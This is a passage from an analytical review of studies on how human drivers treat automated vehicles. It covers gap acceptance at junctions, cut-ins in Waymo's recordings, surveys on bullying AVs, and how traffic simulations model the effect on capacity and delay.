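Mohammad and colleagues noticed that Soni's and Trende's teams gave participants information about AVs and found smaller gaps, while three studies that gave no such information found no difference. Mohammad's team suggests that the information may produce the effect, and recommends testing this. The support is limited because two of the three studies without information concern pedestrians, and only the third, a simulator experiment at T-junctions, concerns drivers.

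If information were the cause, the effect should be absent when participants have none and present when they have it. Neither holds consistently.

| Experiment | Told that AVs are cautious | Time limit | Smaller gaps ahead of AVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soni and colleagues, early AV runs | No | No | Yes |
| Soni and colleagues, after positive information | Yes | No | Yes, and smaller than before |
| Trende and colleagues, timed block | Yes | Yes | Yes |
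| Trende and colleagues, untimed block | Yes | No | No |
| TRL, junction task | Yes | No | No difference by vehicle; 0.2 s smaller when most cars were AVs |
| Mohammad and colleagues | No | No | No |

The Dutch field test is the main problem for the hypothesis. Its participants read the information only before their last three AV runs, not before the experiment as Mohammad and colleagues describe, and their gaps ahead of the AV were already smaller in the earlier runs. Conversely, TRL's participants and Trende's untimed drivers knew that AVs were cautious but did not clearly take advantage of it.

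However, drivers can have strong beliefs about AVs without a briefing from the experimenter. Twelve of Soni's 18 participants worked in science, technology or engineering, and the Prius had "Self-driving" written on its side. Mohammad's participants rated their familiarity with AVs at 2.4 out of 5 and the safety of AVs at 2.9. Existing beliefs may therefore matter even where the briefing does not, but none of these studies measured beliefs in a way that allows comparison between them.

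The driver's potential gain may matter as much. In Trende's study, the only usable gap required the next car to brake, so an AV that always yields was useful to someone short of time. TRL's drivers had no reason to hurry, and a longer gap was always about to arrive. An oncoming AV that brakes gives an overtaking driver somewhat more room, but relying on it means risking a head-on crash. This would fit Millard-Ball's argument that people exploit AVs because they benefit from doing so. It does not explain why Soni's participants, who had no deadline, indicated smaller gaps. Perhaps this was because gesturing carried no risk, but they also moved in closer ahead of the AV when they were actually driving.

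Comparing the experiments cannot separate the causes, because they also differ in manoeuvre, speed and country, and one took place on a road and three in simulators. Doing so would require a single experiment that varied the information, time pressure and type of vehicle. Different participants would have to receive different information, and some none at all, because people cannot forget what they have read. AVs and HVs would have to appear in mixed order, close enough for participants to recognise them. However, participants who see both in quick succession may guess what the researchers are looking for and behave accordingly.

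### Junctions with stop signs on every approach

In recordings of ordinary traffic, drivers aren't influenced by what experimenters say. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* uses Waymo's and Lyft's recordings to compare encounters at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Nobody has automatic priority there, so drivers have to work out who goes first.

The researchers located the junctions by finding groups of stop signs on the companies' maps. They kept pairs of vehicles whose paths crossed or merged if the second vehicle reached the shared point within 10 s of the first leaving it and at least one of the two changed speed by more than 3 m/s. This gave 1,185 crossing and 1,424 merging encounters. A human driver went second after an AV in 497 of them, and after another human driver in 1,639.

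The main measure was post-encroachment time, the time between the first vehicle leaving the shared point and the second arriving there. A shorter time means a narrower miss. The researchers also calculated the hardest braking the second driver would have needed to stop before that point.

| Encounter, with a human driver going second | Post-encroachment time after an AV | After an HV | Braking needed after an AV | After an HV |
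|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, crossing | 3.83 s | 4.08 s | 0.69 m/s² | 0.53 m/s² |
| Waymo, merging | 3.43 s | 3.97 s | 0.89 m/s² | 0.58 m/s² |
| Lyft, crossing | 3.85 s | 4.68 s | 0.88 m/s² | 0.61 m/s² |
| Lyft, merging | 3.33 s | 4.62 s | 0.85 m/s² | 0.59 m/s² |

Human drivers arrived sooner after an AV than after an HV in all four comparisons. For Lyft, the differences were 0.8 and 1.3 s, both clearly significant. For Waymo, the difference was 0.25 s in crossing encounters (p = 0.10) and 0.54 s in merging ones, where it was significant in only one of two tests. The shortest time to collision (TTC) was also lower after an AV in every comparison, by 0.5 to 1.3 s. The researchers describe the contrast between the two groups as "less apparent" and say that people drove similarly towards AVs and HVs, but the differences they report are fairly consistent.

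On average, none of these encounters was dangerous. The braking needed was about half the 1.67 m/s² that the typical IDM driver finds comfortable. For crossing vehicles, the researchers also define TTC as the second car's distance from the shared point divided by its speed. This does not account for whether the first car has already passed it, so we should not compare it with the 1.5 s near-miss threshold for car-following.

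Post-encroachment time can be shorter with an AV even if people are just as patient with it. Suppose a waiting driver always sets off when the other car enters the junction and reaches the shared point 6 s later. If the other car clears that point in 2 s, the post-encroachment time is 4 s. If the other car is an AV and takes 2.8 s, the time falls to 3.2 s. When Lyft's AVs went second, they pulled away more gently than people did. If they were equally slow when they went first, this could account for part of the larger difference in Lyft's recordings.

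The speeds don't show a general increase in boldness either. People crossed the shared point 0.5 to 1 m/s more slowly after a Waymo AV than after an HV. After a Lyft AV, they crossed it 0.5 m/s faster than after an HV in crossing encounters, and at about the same speed when merging.

To find out whether people push in ahead of AVs, the researchers used time advantage, which compares when each vehicle would reach the shared point if it kept its current speed. They estimated this at each moment. If the vehicle that went first had earlier been on course to arrive second, they took this as a possible sign that it had forced its way through. Such cases were more common when a human driver went ahead of a Lyft AV than ahead of a Waymo AV. The researchers conclude that people took advantage of Lyft's more conservative cars.

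This measure is poorly suited to stop signs. A driver who arrives first and stops, as the law requires, has a speed of zero and so no predicted arrival time. An AV 40 m away and moving at 10 m/s would have a predicted arrival time of 4 s. The measure would count the waiting driver as behind, and then as having gained the lead, when that driver simply took their turn.

A simpler check is to count how often each side went first. The human driver went first in 283 of 496 encounters with Lyft's AVs (57 per cent) and in 190 of 474 with Waymo's (40 per cent). If the order depended only on who arrived first, and neither side tended to arrive earlier, each would go first about half the time. So Lyft's AVs seem to have given way more often than expected, and Waymo's less often.

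When Lyft's AVs went second, they reached the shared point on average more than 7 s after the human driver had left it, so the 10 s limit probably excluded some encounters in which they gave way. The true share of human drivers who went ahead of Lyft's AVs is therefore likely to be higher than 57 per cent. Some of these drivers may not have been pushing in, though, because an AV that waits a long time may be offering its turn.

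The researchers also suggest that people behave more consistently around AVs, because post-encroachment times varied less when a human driver went through the junction after an AV than after another person. The standard deviation was smaller in all four comparisons, most clearly in Waymo's merging encounters (0.97 against 1.88 s). But each time depends on both vehicles, and one company's AVs probably leave the junction more uniformly than human drivers do. That would reduce the variation even if the people going second behaved no more consistently. In three of the four comparisons, the braking that people needed was no more consistent after an AV than after a human driver.

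## Cutting in ahead of an automated vehicle

Drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo AV leave about 2 m less room behind them than drivers who cut in ahead of a human driver. But most of the drivers who cut in on AVs in Waymo's recordings were going faster than the AV and pulling away from it, and the shortest gaps were rarer ahead of AVs than ahead of human-driven vehicles. Both findings count against the view of many commentators that people will bully AVs in this way because an AV will always brake. Survey results differ on whether people would push in on an AV more readily than on a person, and there is little direct evidence of drivers doing so deliberately.

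### Why a driver might take the space

The exploitation argument comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game to pedestrians. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball describes crossing a road as an instant calculation of the odds of survival. Pedestrians usually let cars go first, even when they have priority themselves, because the driver might be drunk or distracted and a pedestrian has far more to lose. An AV is never drunk or distracted, so a pedestrian can step out and make it stop.

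Drivers could make the same calculation before cutting in. Suppose that cutting in saves a driver 5 s, and that the driver would accept 50,000 s of delay (about 14 hours) to avoid a crash. Cutting in is then worthwhile if the chance of a crash is below 1 in 10,000. A driver who thinks that 1 in 1,000 human drivers would fail to brake in time should not cut in ahead of one, but should cut in ahead of an AV if they put its chance of failing at 1 in 100,000.

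Drivers probably have less incentive than pedestrians to take advantage of an AV's reliability. Cutting in on a human driver is already fairly safe, since both cars are moving the same way and their occupants are protected, so an AV's reliability removes less risk. Millard-Ball's remark about cutting in concerned AVs doing it to each other.

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou offer a rival explanation, which they call implicit recalibration. Drivers may have learned that AVs brake smoothly and reliably, and so judge a smaller gap to be safe, without meaning to take advantage of the AV or make it give way.

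A driver might also misread the AV. Vice's *Driving is social, autonomous cars aren't, argues computer scientist* describes a video in which a driver mistook the space between two self-driving cars for a polite invitation to merge. The rear car was only keeping its normal following distance.

These explanations predict different behaviour in some situations. A driver who exploits AVs should do so mainly when there is something to gain, as Trende's participants did under time pressure. A driver who trusts an AV's brakes should accept smaller gaps even when not in a hurry. Soni's participants did this, and once they had read that the apparent AV was cautious, they also moved back in closer to it after overtaking.

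### Cut-ins in Waymo's recordings

Alhuraish and colleagues searched 25,906 clips from Waymo's motion data, each 9.1 s long. They used only clips in which the AV kept above 5 m/s for at least five seconds on a motorway or main road. A lane change counted as a cut-in if it met eight conditions:

- The car changing lane travelled at 2 m/s or more throughout.
- Its position crossed from the neighbouring lane into the target vehicle's lane.
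- Its front bumper was within 25 m of the target vehicle when it entered the lane.
- The lane change took between 0.5 and 6 s.
- It finished ahead of the target vehicle.
- Its sideways speed reached at least 0.3 m/s.
- The recordings did not label it as parked or stationary.
- Its centre ended up within 1.5 m of the middle of the target vehicle's lane.

The target vehicle was either the AV or any other vehicle within 75 m of it. The detector found 706 cut-ins ahead of AVs and 3,172 ahead of HVs. The main measure was the gap between the rear of the car cutting in and the front of the target vehicle when the car entered the lane. The median gap was 7.58 m ahead of AVs and 9.57 m ahead of HVs, a difference of 1.99 m (p < 0.001).

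The distributions of gaps ahead of AVs and HVs overlap heavily. Based on the reported effect size, a randomly chosen gap ahead of an AV would be shorter than one ahead of an HV about 57 per cent of the time.

Cars cutting in on AVs were also faster, with a median speed of 51.7 km/h against 37.7 km/h for those cutting in on HVs. Gaps were still shorter ahead of AVs when the comparison included only targets travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, with a median of 7.51 m across 291 cut-ins, against 9.25 m across 1,007 cut-ins ahead of HVs. Faster roads therefore don't fully explain the difference, although speeds could still differ within that 25 km/h range.

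The detector may have caused some of the difference. The median lane change lasted 0.60 s in both groups, barely above the 0.5 s minimum, so the detector may have captured only part of each manoeuvre or counted some drifting cars as cut-ins. Positions were also plotted relative to the AV's heading. At 75 m ahead, a bend with a radius of 500 m shifts a car 5.6 m sideways, more than the width of a lane. Unless the detector corrected for this, some cars that stayed in their lane on a bend could have counted as cutting in on an HV. The error would be much smaller close to the AV.

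### Whether the shorter gaps are more dangerous

Alhuraish and colleagues treat gaps under 10 m as an elevated risk, and such gaps were more common ahead of AVs (68.0 per cent against 51.8 per cent). The whole difference comes from gaps of 5 to 10 m.

| Gap on entering the lane | Ahead of AVs | Ahead of HVs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

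The shortest gaps were about a third less common ahead of AVs, and with samples this large the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If drivers were exploiting AVs, these gaps should have been more common.

The speeds also make the gaps look less dangerous. In 91.4 per cent of the cut-ins ahead of AVs, the car cutting in was at least as fast as the AV, so the gap was not closing as the car entered the lane. The median car cutting in was 6.9 km/h faster than the AV, compared with 3.8 km/h faster for cut-ins ahead of HVs. The researchers write at one point that the AV was the faster vehicle in these cases, but their own figures show the reverse. They also take the larger speed difference as a sign of exploitation, describing it as drivers approaching the AV at a higher closing speed, but a faster car that is already ahead of the AV is moving away from it.

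If the cars kept those median speeds for two more seconds, the gap would grow to about 11.4 m ahead of the AV and 11.7 m ahead of the HV, and nearly all of the 2 m difference would be gone. Drivers who are pulling away can reasonably accept a smaller gap, whether the vehicle behind them is an AV or an HV.

Time to collision (TTC) is defined only when the following vehicle is faster than the one cutting in, which was true of 61 cut-ins ahead of the AV. The median TTC was 10.2 s in these cut-ins and 8.3 s in those ahead of HVs. The difference was not significant, and both medians are far above the usual near-miss threshold of 1.5 s. Over the two seconds after a cut-in, the median AV slowed by 2.4 km/h and the median HV by 1.4 km/h. The AV's deceleration was only about 0.3 m/s², a fifth of the comfortable deceleration of a typical IDM driver.

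Cutting in becomes dangerous if the driver then brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 45 km/h when the front one brakes to a stop, and the AV brakes equally hard half a second later. The AV covers 6.25 m in that half-second, so a 7.58 m gap shrinks to 1.3 m and a 9.57 m gap to 3.3 m. In an example that Alhuraish and colleagues replay, the driver slowed down after entering the lane, the gap shrank to 5.0 m and the TTC fell to 1.1 s. They call the example representative, but the AV was already closing on the car when the car entered the lane, which happened in fewer than one in ten cases.

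The paper's median minimum distance during lane changes ahead of AVs, 12.1 m, is hard to interpret because it is longer than the median gap at entry. That is impossible if both are bumper-to-bumper distances over the same period. The figures would make sense if the minimum distance was measured between the cars' centres, which would add roughly a car's length.

### The space an AV leaves

The vehicle behind largely determines how much space a driver has to cut into. If an AV follows the car ahead at 45 km/h with a time gap of 1.6 s, the space is 20 m long. A 4.7 m car that moves into the middle of it has 7.65 m behind it, which is almost exactly the median in Waymo's data. A gap of that size can therefore occur without any change in the driver's attitude.

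This could also explain why gaps ahead of AVs varied so little. The 95 per cent range for the median gap was 7.43 to 7.80 m ahead of AVs and 9.14 to 9.99 m ahead of HVs. AVs had less than a quarter as many cut-ins, so their range should have been about twice as wide if the gaps varied equally, but it was less than half as wide. An AV that keeps a steady distance leaves a similar space each time, whereas human drivers leave spaces that range from too small to enter to large enough for several cars. That would produce fewer very short gaps and fewer long ones ahead of AVs, as in the table.

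Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the AV's following distance from drivers' intentions, but they still recommend that AVs add at least 2 m to their safety buffer near neighbouring traffic. If the extra room attracts more cut-ins, it could undo some of the safety gain.

The analysis also leaves out the gaps that drivers refused, so it can't be used to estimate a critical gap. Human drivers can also speed up to stop others from cutting in, which removes some short gaps from the HV group. The accepted gaps ahead of HVs would then be longer on average even if drivers were equally willing to cut in on either type of vehicle.

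Comparing how often drivers cut in on each vehicle would test more directly whether they single out AVs. The paper reports 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of HVs and suggests that an AV's longer following distance offers fewer opportunities, although a longer gap should offer more. A simpler explanation is that each clip contains one AV and usually several HVs. If an average clip had ten HVs that drivers could have cut in on, the AV would have had more than twice as many cut-ins as a typical HV. But AVs that drive slower than the surrounding traffic would attract more lane changes anyway, as slow human drivers do.

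### What drivers say they would do

In surveys, researchers can ask about intent directly, but what people say they would do may differ from what they do.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, surveyed 998 drivers in China and South Korea. The survey described eleven situations, such as being stuck behind a slow car that the driver could overtake on the wrong side. Half the participants imagined the other vehicle was an AV, and half imagined a person was driving it. Overall, people reported a greater intention to bully AVs than human drivers. Their attitude towards AVs barely predicted this intention, with a correlation of −0.087, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation.

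Drivers may cut in on AVs partly because mistreating a machine seems less wrong, apart from anything they believe about its braking. In *Is it OK to bully automated cars?* (Liu, Zhai and Li, 2022), 956 people watched a video in which a car repeatedly braked hard in front of the vehicle that was filming. Those asked about the behaviour "toward the AV" found it more acceptable, less risky and less immoral than those asked about the same behaviour towards a human driver. When the question didn't mention the victim, the judgements did not differ.

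Drivers may also cut in out of anger. In a talk, *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, Liu (2022) reported that 622 people expected to be angrier at an AV than at a person who drove in the same annoying way. But in another study from the same group, people were as willing to be courteous and patient with AVs as with conventional cars.

Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, examined whether how people drive around automated vehicles depends on their driving style. They sorted 36 people into aggressive, moderate and defensive groups of 12, using a questionnaire about how often they did things like tailgating or honking in anger. Because the pandemic prevented in-person sessions, participants joined a video call, watched recordings from a driving simulator and imagined that they were driving. Automated vehicles were purple and human-driven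 vehicles were blue, and the researchers told participants which kind was coming.

Participants first watched six scenes of following a car and said whether they would do anything other than keep following. The odds of a yes were about 5 times as high for an AV as for an HV among aggressive drivers, and about 10 times as high among moderate drivers. Defensive drivers showed no significant difference. Ma and Zhang counted any plan to overtake, change lanes or honk as aggressive unless the reason was safety, and they had programmed the AV to make more cautious decisions than the HV. Participants may just have wanted to get past a hesitant car.

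The next four scenes are closer to exploitation. In one, the participant wanted to turn left across an oncoming vehicle and could wait or go first. The video stopped before the other vehicle reacted. Aggressive drivers chose the pushy option more often against AVs, with an odds ratio of 2.64 (p = 0.04). If they had pushed in on half of the HVs, they would have pushed in on 73 per cent of the AVs. The moderate and defensive groups showed no such effect.

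This result is fragile because it rests on 12 people making four choices for each kind of vehicle, and correcting for testing three groups would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017. Across all 36 people, the type of vehicle made no significant difference (p = 0.19). The effect also didn't vary significantly between the groups (p = 0.34), so the data don't establish that aggressive drivers respond differently from the others.

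Ma and Zhang suggest that Trende's untimed drivers didn't exploit AVs because too few of them were aggressive. This explanation doesn't fit Soni's field test, in which most of the men indicated smaller gaps ahead of the AV. The aggressive drivers in Ma and Zhang's study also felt more anxious and less safe following an AV than an HV, which makes it hard to believe that they trusted how it drove.

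The idea that aggressive drivers welcome AVs as easy targets has an older source. TechRadar's *Road rage drivers will bully self-driving cars, suggests study*, which covered research by the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear, gave this as the reason such drivers were looking forward to AVs. Ma and Zhang are more cautious in describing a survey of European drivers by Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019). They say it found that aggressive drivers were more open to AVs, but that the researchers only speculated about why.

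One Chinese survey suggests the opposite. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) asked 194 drivers in Wuhan, where driverless taxis already operate, how likely they were to push ahead in five situations. Their average scores were lower for AVs than for HVs in four situations and equal in the fifth. Where a road lost a lane, for example, the score for changing lanes was 3.46 with an AV and 3.65 with an HV, on a scale from 1 to 5.

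But He and colleagues averaged only the answers from 3 to 5, leaving out everyone who answered 1 or 2. If half of the drivers would never cut in front of a human-driven vehicle but all of them would cut in front of an automated one, the two averages could still be equal. Their p-value (0.043) also matches a test comparing four pairs of averages rather than the answers of 194 people.

Few drivers seem to expect an AV to get out of the way. *Analysis of bullying behavior by human-driven vehicles toward automated vehicles* (Wang, Xiao and Liang, 2026) reports a survey of 407 drivers in Changsha about a junction without signals, where an AV approaching from the right had priority. Of these drivers, 28.8 per cent agreed that the AV would take evasive action if they went first. Among those aged 18 to 30, who made up four-fifths of the sample, the average intention to go first was about 2.6 out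 of 5, slightly on the unlikely side. The survey didn't include a comparison with a human-driven car, so it can't show whether drivers would have been less willing to go ahead of one. The strongest predictor of intention was social pressure, measured by questions such as whether they would go first if a passenger urged them to.

### What drivers have been seen to do

Liu defines bullying as improper or violent behaviour intended to cause damage or impede another vehicle. Recordings of positions and speeds can't identify bullying in this sense, because they don't show intent.

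He and colleagues came closer by sending observers to ride in Wuhan's driverless taxis for two weeks. The observers logged 367 emergency brakings and the cause of each. The published statistics imply that about a third were to avoid "rushed vehicles", a category the researchers link to aggressive human driving on multi-lane roads. But the observers judged the causes themselves. They also didn't ride in human-driven taxis on the same roads, so the study can't establish whether drivers treat AVs worse than other cars. The team also questioned 32 taxi test operators, and only two named malicious overtaking as a reason for taking over the controls.

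Most reports of open hostility towards AVs do not involve taking the vehicle's space. Stern, in *Top 12 Ways People Could Prank a Fully Driverless Vehicle*, mentions more than 20 incidents in police records from Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was testing. Some people swerved towards the cars, but others threw rocks, and one pointed a gun. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes five men on e-bikes who surrounded a Waymo in Los Angeles and banged on its windows for about five minutes while it stood still. The men relied on the car to stop, as Millard-Ball predicted pedestrians would, but they were not drivers trying to save time.

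In simulators, an AV's driving clearly influences how people drive around it. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, found that people accelerated differently depending on whether an AV yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. When researchers for *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) asked participants how the other cars' behaviour had affected them, the answers split almost evenly. Some said they had sped up and merged in front, while others had left more room or waited, especially when a car seemed reckless.

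Engineers are already trying to remove the incentive to cut in. *Anti-bullying Adaptive Cruise Control* (2024) describes a controller that estimates each nearby driver's style and adjusts the AV's driving accordingly. The controller protected the AV's space in simulations, but the simulated drivers lacked the randomness of real people.

Waymo's cars have also changed how they drive. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that they used to let others go first at stop signs and let them merge, but now drive more assertively. The cut-ins in the public recordings date from 2021 or earlier, when the cars gave way more often.

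That change makes it possible to distinguish between the two main explanations. Drivers who cut in close because a Waymo always yielded should now leave more room, at least once they notice the difference, but those who relied on its brakes have no reason to change if it still brakes as dependably. Comparing new recordings with the old ones would test this, as long as the analysis allows for any change in the distance that the AVs keep.

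## How traffic models represent the difference, and what it means for flow and crashes

Researchers mostly predict how AVs will affect congestion using microscopic simulation, in which software moves each vehicle according to a formula. Most of these simulations assume that people follow AVs the same way they follow other cars. In a single lane of traffic, that assumption probably causes little error, because the measured differences are small. It may matter more at junctions, where delays in one simulation were much longer when drivers responded to AVs, although the evidence that real drivers respond that way is weak. Following AVs more closely would also leave drivers less time to react when an AV brakes, but we can't tell from crash reports whether drivers do this.

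### The same rules behind every leader

Reddy and colleagues list eight simulation studies of mixed traffic that based their rules for human drivers on traffic without AVs. They found only two that gave drivers different rules behind an AV, and both assumed that people would leave a larger gap.

Hua, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Lane Policies on Freeway Traffic*, simulated ways of dividing freeway lanes between connected AVs and human drivers. The simulated drivers kept 1.8 s behind a human-driven vehicle and 2.4 s behind an AV. Li, Xiao and colleagues expected drivers to be more cautious behind AVs, so their 2023 simulation added up to 10 m to the following distance. Reddy and colleagues point out that neither team had data to support its figure.

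Such assumptions can affect a study's conclusions. Several of Hua's best-performing policies reserved at least one lane for one kind of vehicle. Separating the vehicles means that fewer people follow AVs, and the simulation adds 0.6 s for each person who does. Part of the advantage of separate lanes may therefore come from the assumed 0.6 s.

On city streets, by contrast, most measurements show drivers keeping closer to AVs than to HVs. *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency* (Reddy, Raju and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis of Waymo's recordings at traffic lights. In that analysis, drivers stopped 1.73 m behind an AV and 2.77 m behind an HV, and they set off sooner behind the AV (0.49 s against 1.04 s). In De Zwart's simulator, median headway fell from 2.09 s among human-driven cars to 1.35 s when all the other vehicles were AVs.

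Hua's assumption has some support on fast roads. Huang and colleagues estimated that people keep a time gap about 0.2 s longer behind AVs at 100 km/h, though they had little data at that speed. Hua's figure of 0.6 s is three times as large.

### How much a lane can carry

At the running example's headway of 2.0 s, a lane's capacity is 1,800 cars an hour. If every driver followed 0.15 s closer, the lane would carry about 1,946, or 8 per cent more.

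However, only people directly behind an AV would change their gap. If AVs make up half the traffic and mix at random, a quarter of all vehicles are human-driven and directly behind an AV. The table shows the lane's capacity if those drivers follow 0.15 s closer, as in the 2022 Waymo analysis, or 0.6 s further back, as Hua assumed. It assumes AVs keep the same gaps as people.

| Share of AVs | Human drivers behind AVs, as a share of all vehicles | Capacity if they follow 0.15 s closer | Capacity if they follow 0.6 s further back |
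|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1,812 | 1,753 |
| 25% | 19% | 1,826 | 1,704 |
| 50% | 25% | 1,834 | 1,674 |
| 75% | 19% | 1,826 | 1,704 |

The measured difference raises capacity by at most 2 per cent, while Hua's assumption lowers it by up to 7 per cent. A simulation that ignores the difference would therefore be more accurate than one that uses Hua's assumption.

The gaps that AVs keep matter more than the gaps people keep behind them. At a 50 per cent share, changing every AV's gap has twice the effect of changing the gap of every human driver behind an AV by the same amount, because there are twice as many AVs as human drivers following one. Saljoqi and colleagues cite an estimate that automated systems already on sale could cut capacity by up to 35 per cent. Reddy, Raju and colleagues cite a simulation in which AVs with long time gaps slightly reduced capacity, and improved it only above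 a 70 per cent share.

This arithmetic applies only to steady traffic. Capacity could also rise if steadier driving behind AVs prevented stop-and-go waves, but field tests have produced different results on how far down a line of cars that effect reaches.

### Shorter headways from unchanged drivers

In the motorway simulation by Saljoqi and colleagues described earlier, headways fell as the share of aggressive or cautious AVs rose, although the simulated drivers' rules stayed the same. The paper gives only one set of constants for human drivers, which the team based on its recordings of real participants. The team used VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator in which drivers respond only to changes in distance or relative speed that are large enough to notice. Some constants changed considerably from VISSIM's defaults. The extra distance a driver lets open up before closing it again fell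 from 4 m to 1.34 m. The time-gap constant hardly changed, with a median of 0.91 s against a default of 0.90 s.

The fall in headways was probably larger than it looks, because the published differences appear to be on the roughly logarithmic scale used for the statistical tests, rather than in seconds. If so, headways at a 75 per cent AV share fell by roughly 14 per cent among aggressive AVs and 17 per cent among cautious ones. The difference between the two styles, given earlier as 0.035 s, would be about 3.5 per cent.

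These falls are close to the 13.2 and 17.3 per cent that the same team found among real participants at that share, although the match is worse at lower shares. The formulas don't represent drivers' attitudes to AVs, yet they reproduced most of the change at the highest share, so the participants may not have changed their habits much either.

In Saljoqi and colleagues' study, simulated human drivers changed lanes more often among cautious AVs because the larger gaps gave them more room, and their speeds differed more from those of the cars ahead. The team suggests that this may indicate exploitation of cautious AVs, as in Soni's field test, but the simulated drivers follow a formula and can't choose to exploit an AV.

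### Waiting at a T-junction

Reddy, Raju and colleagues measured how drivers responded to AVs in a driving simulator at TU Delft, then put that response into a traffic simulation. Participants drove along a motorway and a regional road before reaching three T-junctions, where they had to stop before joining a major road. The researchers used data from 95 people. In drives with AVs, half of the other vehicles were automated. Some participants met AVs that followed the car ahead at a time gap of 1.5 s, and others met AVs that kept a gap of 3.5 s. Human-driven cars kept gaps of between 0.5 and 1.5 s.

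In some drives the AVs were yellow so that participants could recognise them. Nobody told participants how the AVs drove. The gaps in traffic at the junctions ranged from 3 to 10 s for every type of vehicle, so any difference in gap acceptance there must have come from the cars' appearance, what participants had learned earlier in the drive, or differences between the groups.

The researchers fitted a logit curve to the decisions in each kind of traffic. Where participants could recognise the 1.5 s AVs, the curves for gaps ahead of AVs and HVs cross at about 6.9 s. For one type of driver, the model predicts that 7 per cent would accept a 5 s gap ahead of an AV, against 13 per cent ahead of an HV. At 9 s, the predictions are 68 per cent ahead of an AV and 48 per cent ahead of an HV. The researchers write that drivers were more willing to pull out ahead of HVs, but this is true only for the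 shorter gaps.

The team then built a T-junction in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, with 600 vehicles an hour on the major road and 200 human drivers an hour joining from the side road. In the runs without adaptation, the side-road drivers used the curve from all-human traffic, while in the runs with adaptation they used the curve for the kind of AV they faced. The table gives median delays for side-road drivers, calculated from the published changes. With no AVs, the median delay was 39 s.

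| Share of AVs | 1.5 s AVs, no adaptation | 1.5 s AVs, unrecognisable, with adaptation | 1.5 s AVs, recognisable, with adaptation | 3.5 s AVs, no adaptation | 3.5 s AVs, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 57 s | 53 s | 93 s | 61 s | 57 s |
| 50% | 69 s | 62 s | 102 s | 94 s | 103 s |
| 75% | 95 s | 92 s | 167 s | 191 s | 209 s |

Delays rose with the share of AVs even when drivers' habits stayed the same. At 600 vehicles an hour, the average headway on the major road is 6 s. If half the vehicles follow 1 s behind another, the rest average 11 s, which is long enough for most people to pull out. If that half follows at 3.5 s instead, the rest average 8.5 s. When AVs leave more room within a group of cars, they shorten the gaps between groups, which side-road drivers need to pull out.

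Adaptation made a large difference only with recognisable 1.5 s AVs. At a 75 per cent AV share, it raised the median delay from 95 to 167 s, an increase of 75 per cent. If 167 s is the true delay, a simulation that ignores adaptation and gives 95 s underestimates it by 43 per cent, not by up to 75 per cent as stated in the abstract.

The researchers did not measure capacity, but a rough calculation suggests that it changed little. If the gaps on the major road vary randomly around 6 s and each lets in at most one car, the fitted curves imply that about 180 cars an hour could join all-human traffic and about 170 could join traffic with recognisable 1.5 s AVs. Both are below the 200 that arrive, so a queue grows throughout the hour, and a capacity difference of about 5 per cent becomes a large difference in delay. This fits the queue left at the end of the hour at a 75 per cent share, where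 the published percentages are consistent with 19 cars without adaptation and 22 with it. On a quieter side road, the same response to AVs would add far less delay.

The estimated response to the vehicle's appearance is uncertain, because its terms had p-values of 0.054 and 0.063. The curves also had no separate baseline for each driver, so they treat several decisions by one person as independent. The researchers applied curves measured with 50 per cent AVs to every other share of AVs. Because participants never had to wait long, the simulated drivers don't become impatient. Someone who had waited nearly three minutes would probably take a smaller gap, so the longest simulated delays are likely to be overestimates.

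On the major road, adaptation changed median delays by less than a second. HVs lost slightly more time, while recognisable 1.5 s AVs lost slightly less because fewer people pulled out in front of them.

The direction of the response also differs from Soni's and Trende's experiments, in which people accepted smaller gaps ahead of AVs. Reddy (2025), in *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles*, argues that the direction depends on trust. In his account, participants accepted smaller gaps ahead of recognisable AVs that drove defensively and larger gaps ahead of those that didn't, and they copied the surrounding traffic when they couldn't recognise the AVs. This suggests that people can learn what to expect from AVs by driving among them, without a briefing. However, the best-fitting curve for the 3.5 s AVs did not include their appearance, so the claim about defensive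 AVs has less support.

### Less time to react

If the car ahead brakes to a stop and the follower brakes equally hard, they avoid a collision as long as the follower reacts within the time gap. The driver in the running example has 1.69 s to react, or 1.54 s when following 0.15 s closer.

When a driver reacts too late to avoid a crash, a small difference in following distance has a large effect on impact speed. If both cars brake at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s and the follower takes 1.8 s to react, a follower who started 25.3 m behind hits the stopped car at about 16 km/h, and one who started 2.25 m closer hits it at about 25 km/h.

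How the leader brakes matters even more. If it brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the closer follower stops with about 5 m to spare. Gentle braking by the AV can therefore make up for a much shorter gap. But a driver who can't see why the AV is braking may react later, and an extra 0.3 s of delay uses up 4.5 m, twice the distance lost by following 0.15 s closer. Reddy and colleagues report this explanation for the most common crash between AVs and HVs in the 2019 analysis of crash records, in which the AV braked suddenly, for example for a pedestrian, and the driver behind did not notice in time.

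According to Reddy, Raju and colleagues' summary of Stange's simulator study, dangerous headways of under 1 s behind AVs became more common as the share of AVs rose. Some of that increase would occur even if drivers followed AVs no more closely, because a driver on a road with more AVs spends more time behind them.

### Crashes in which people run into AVs

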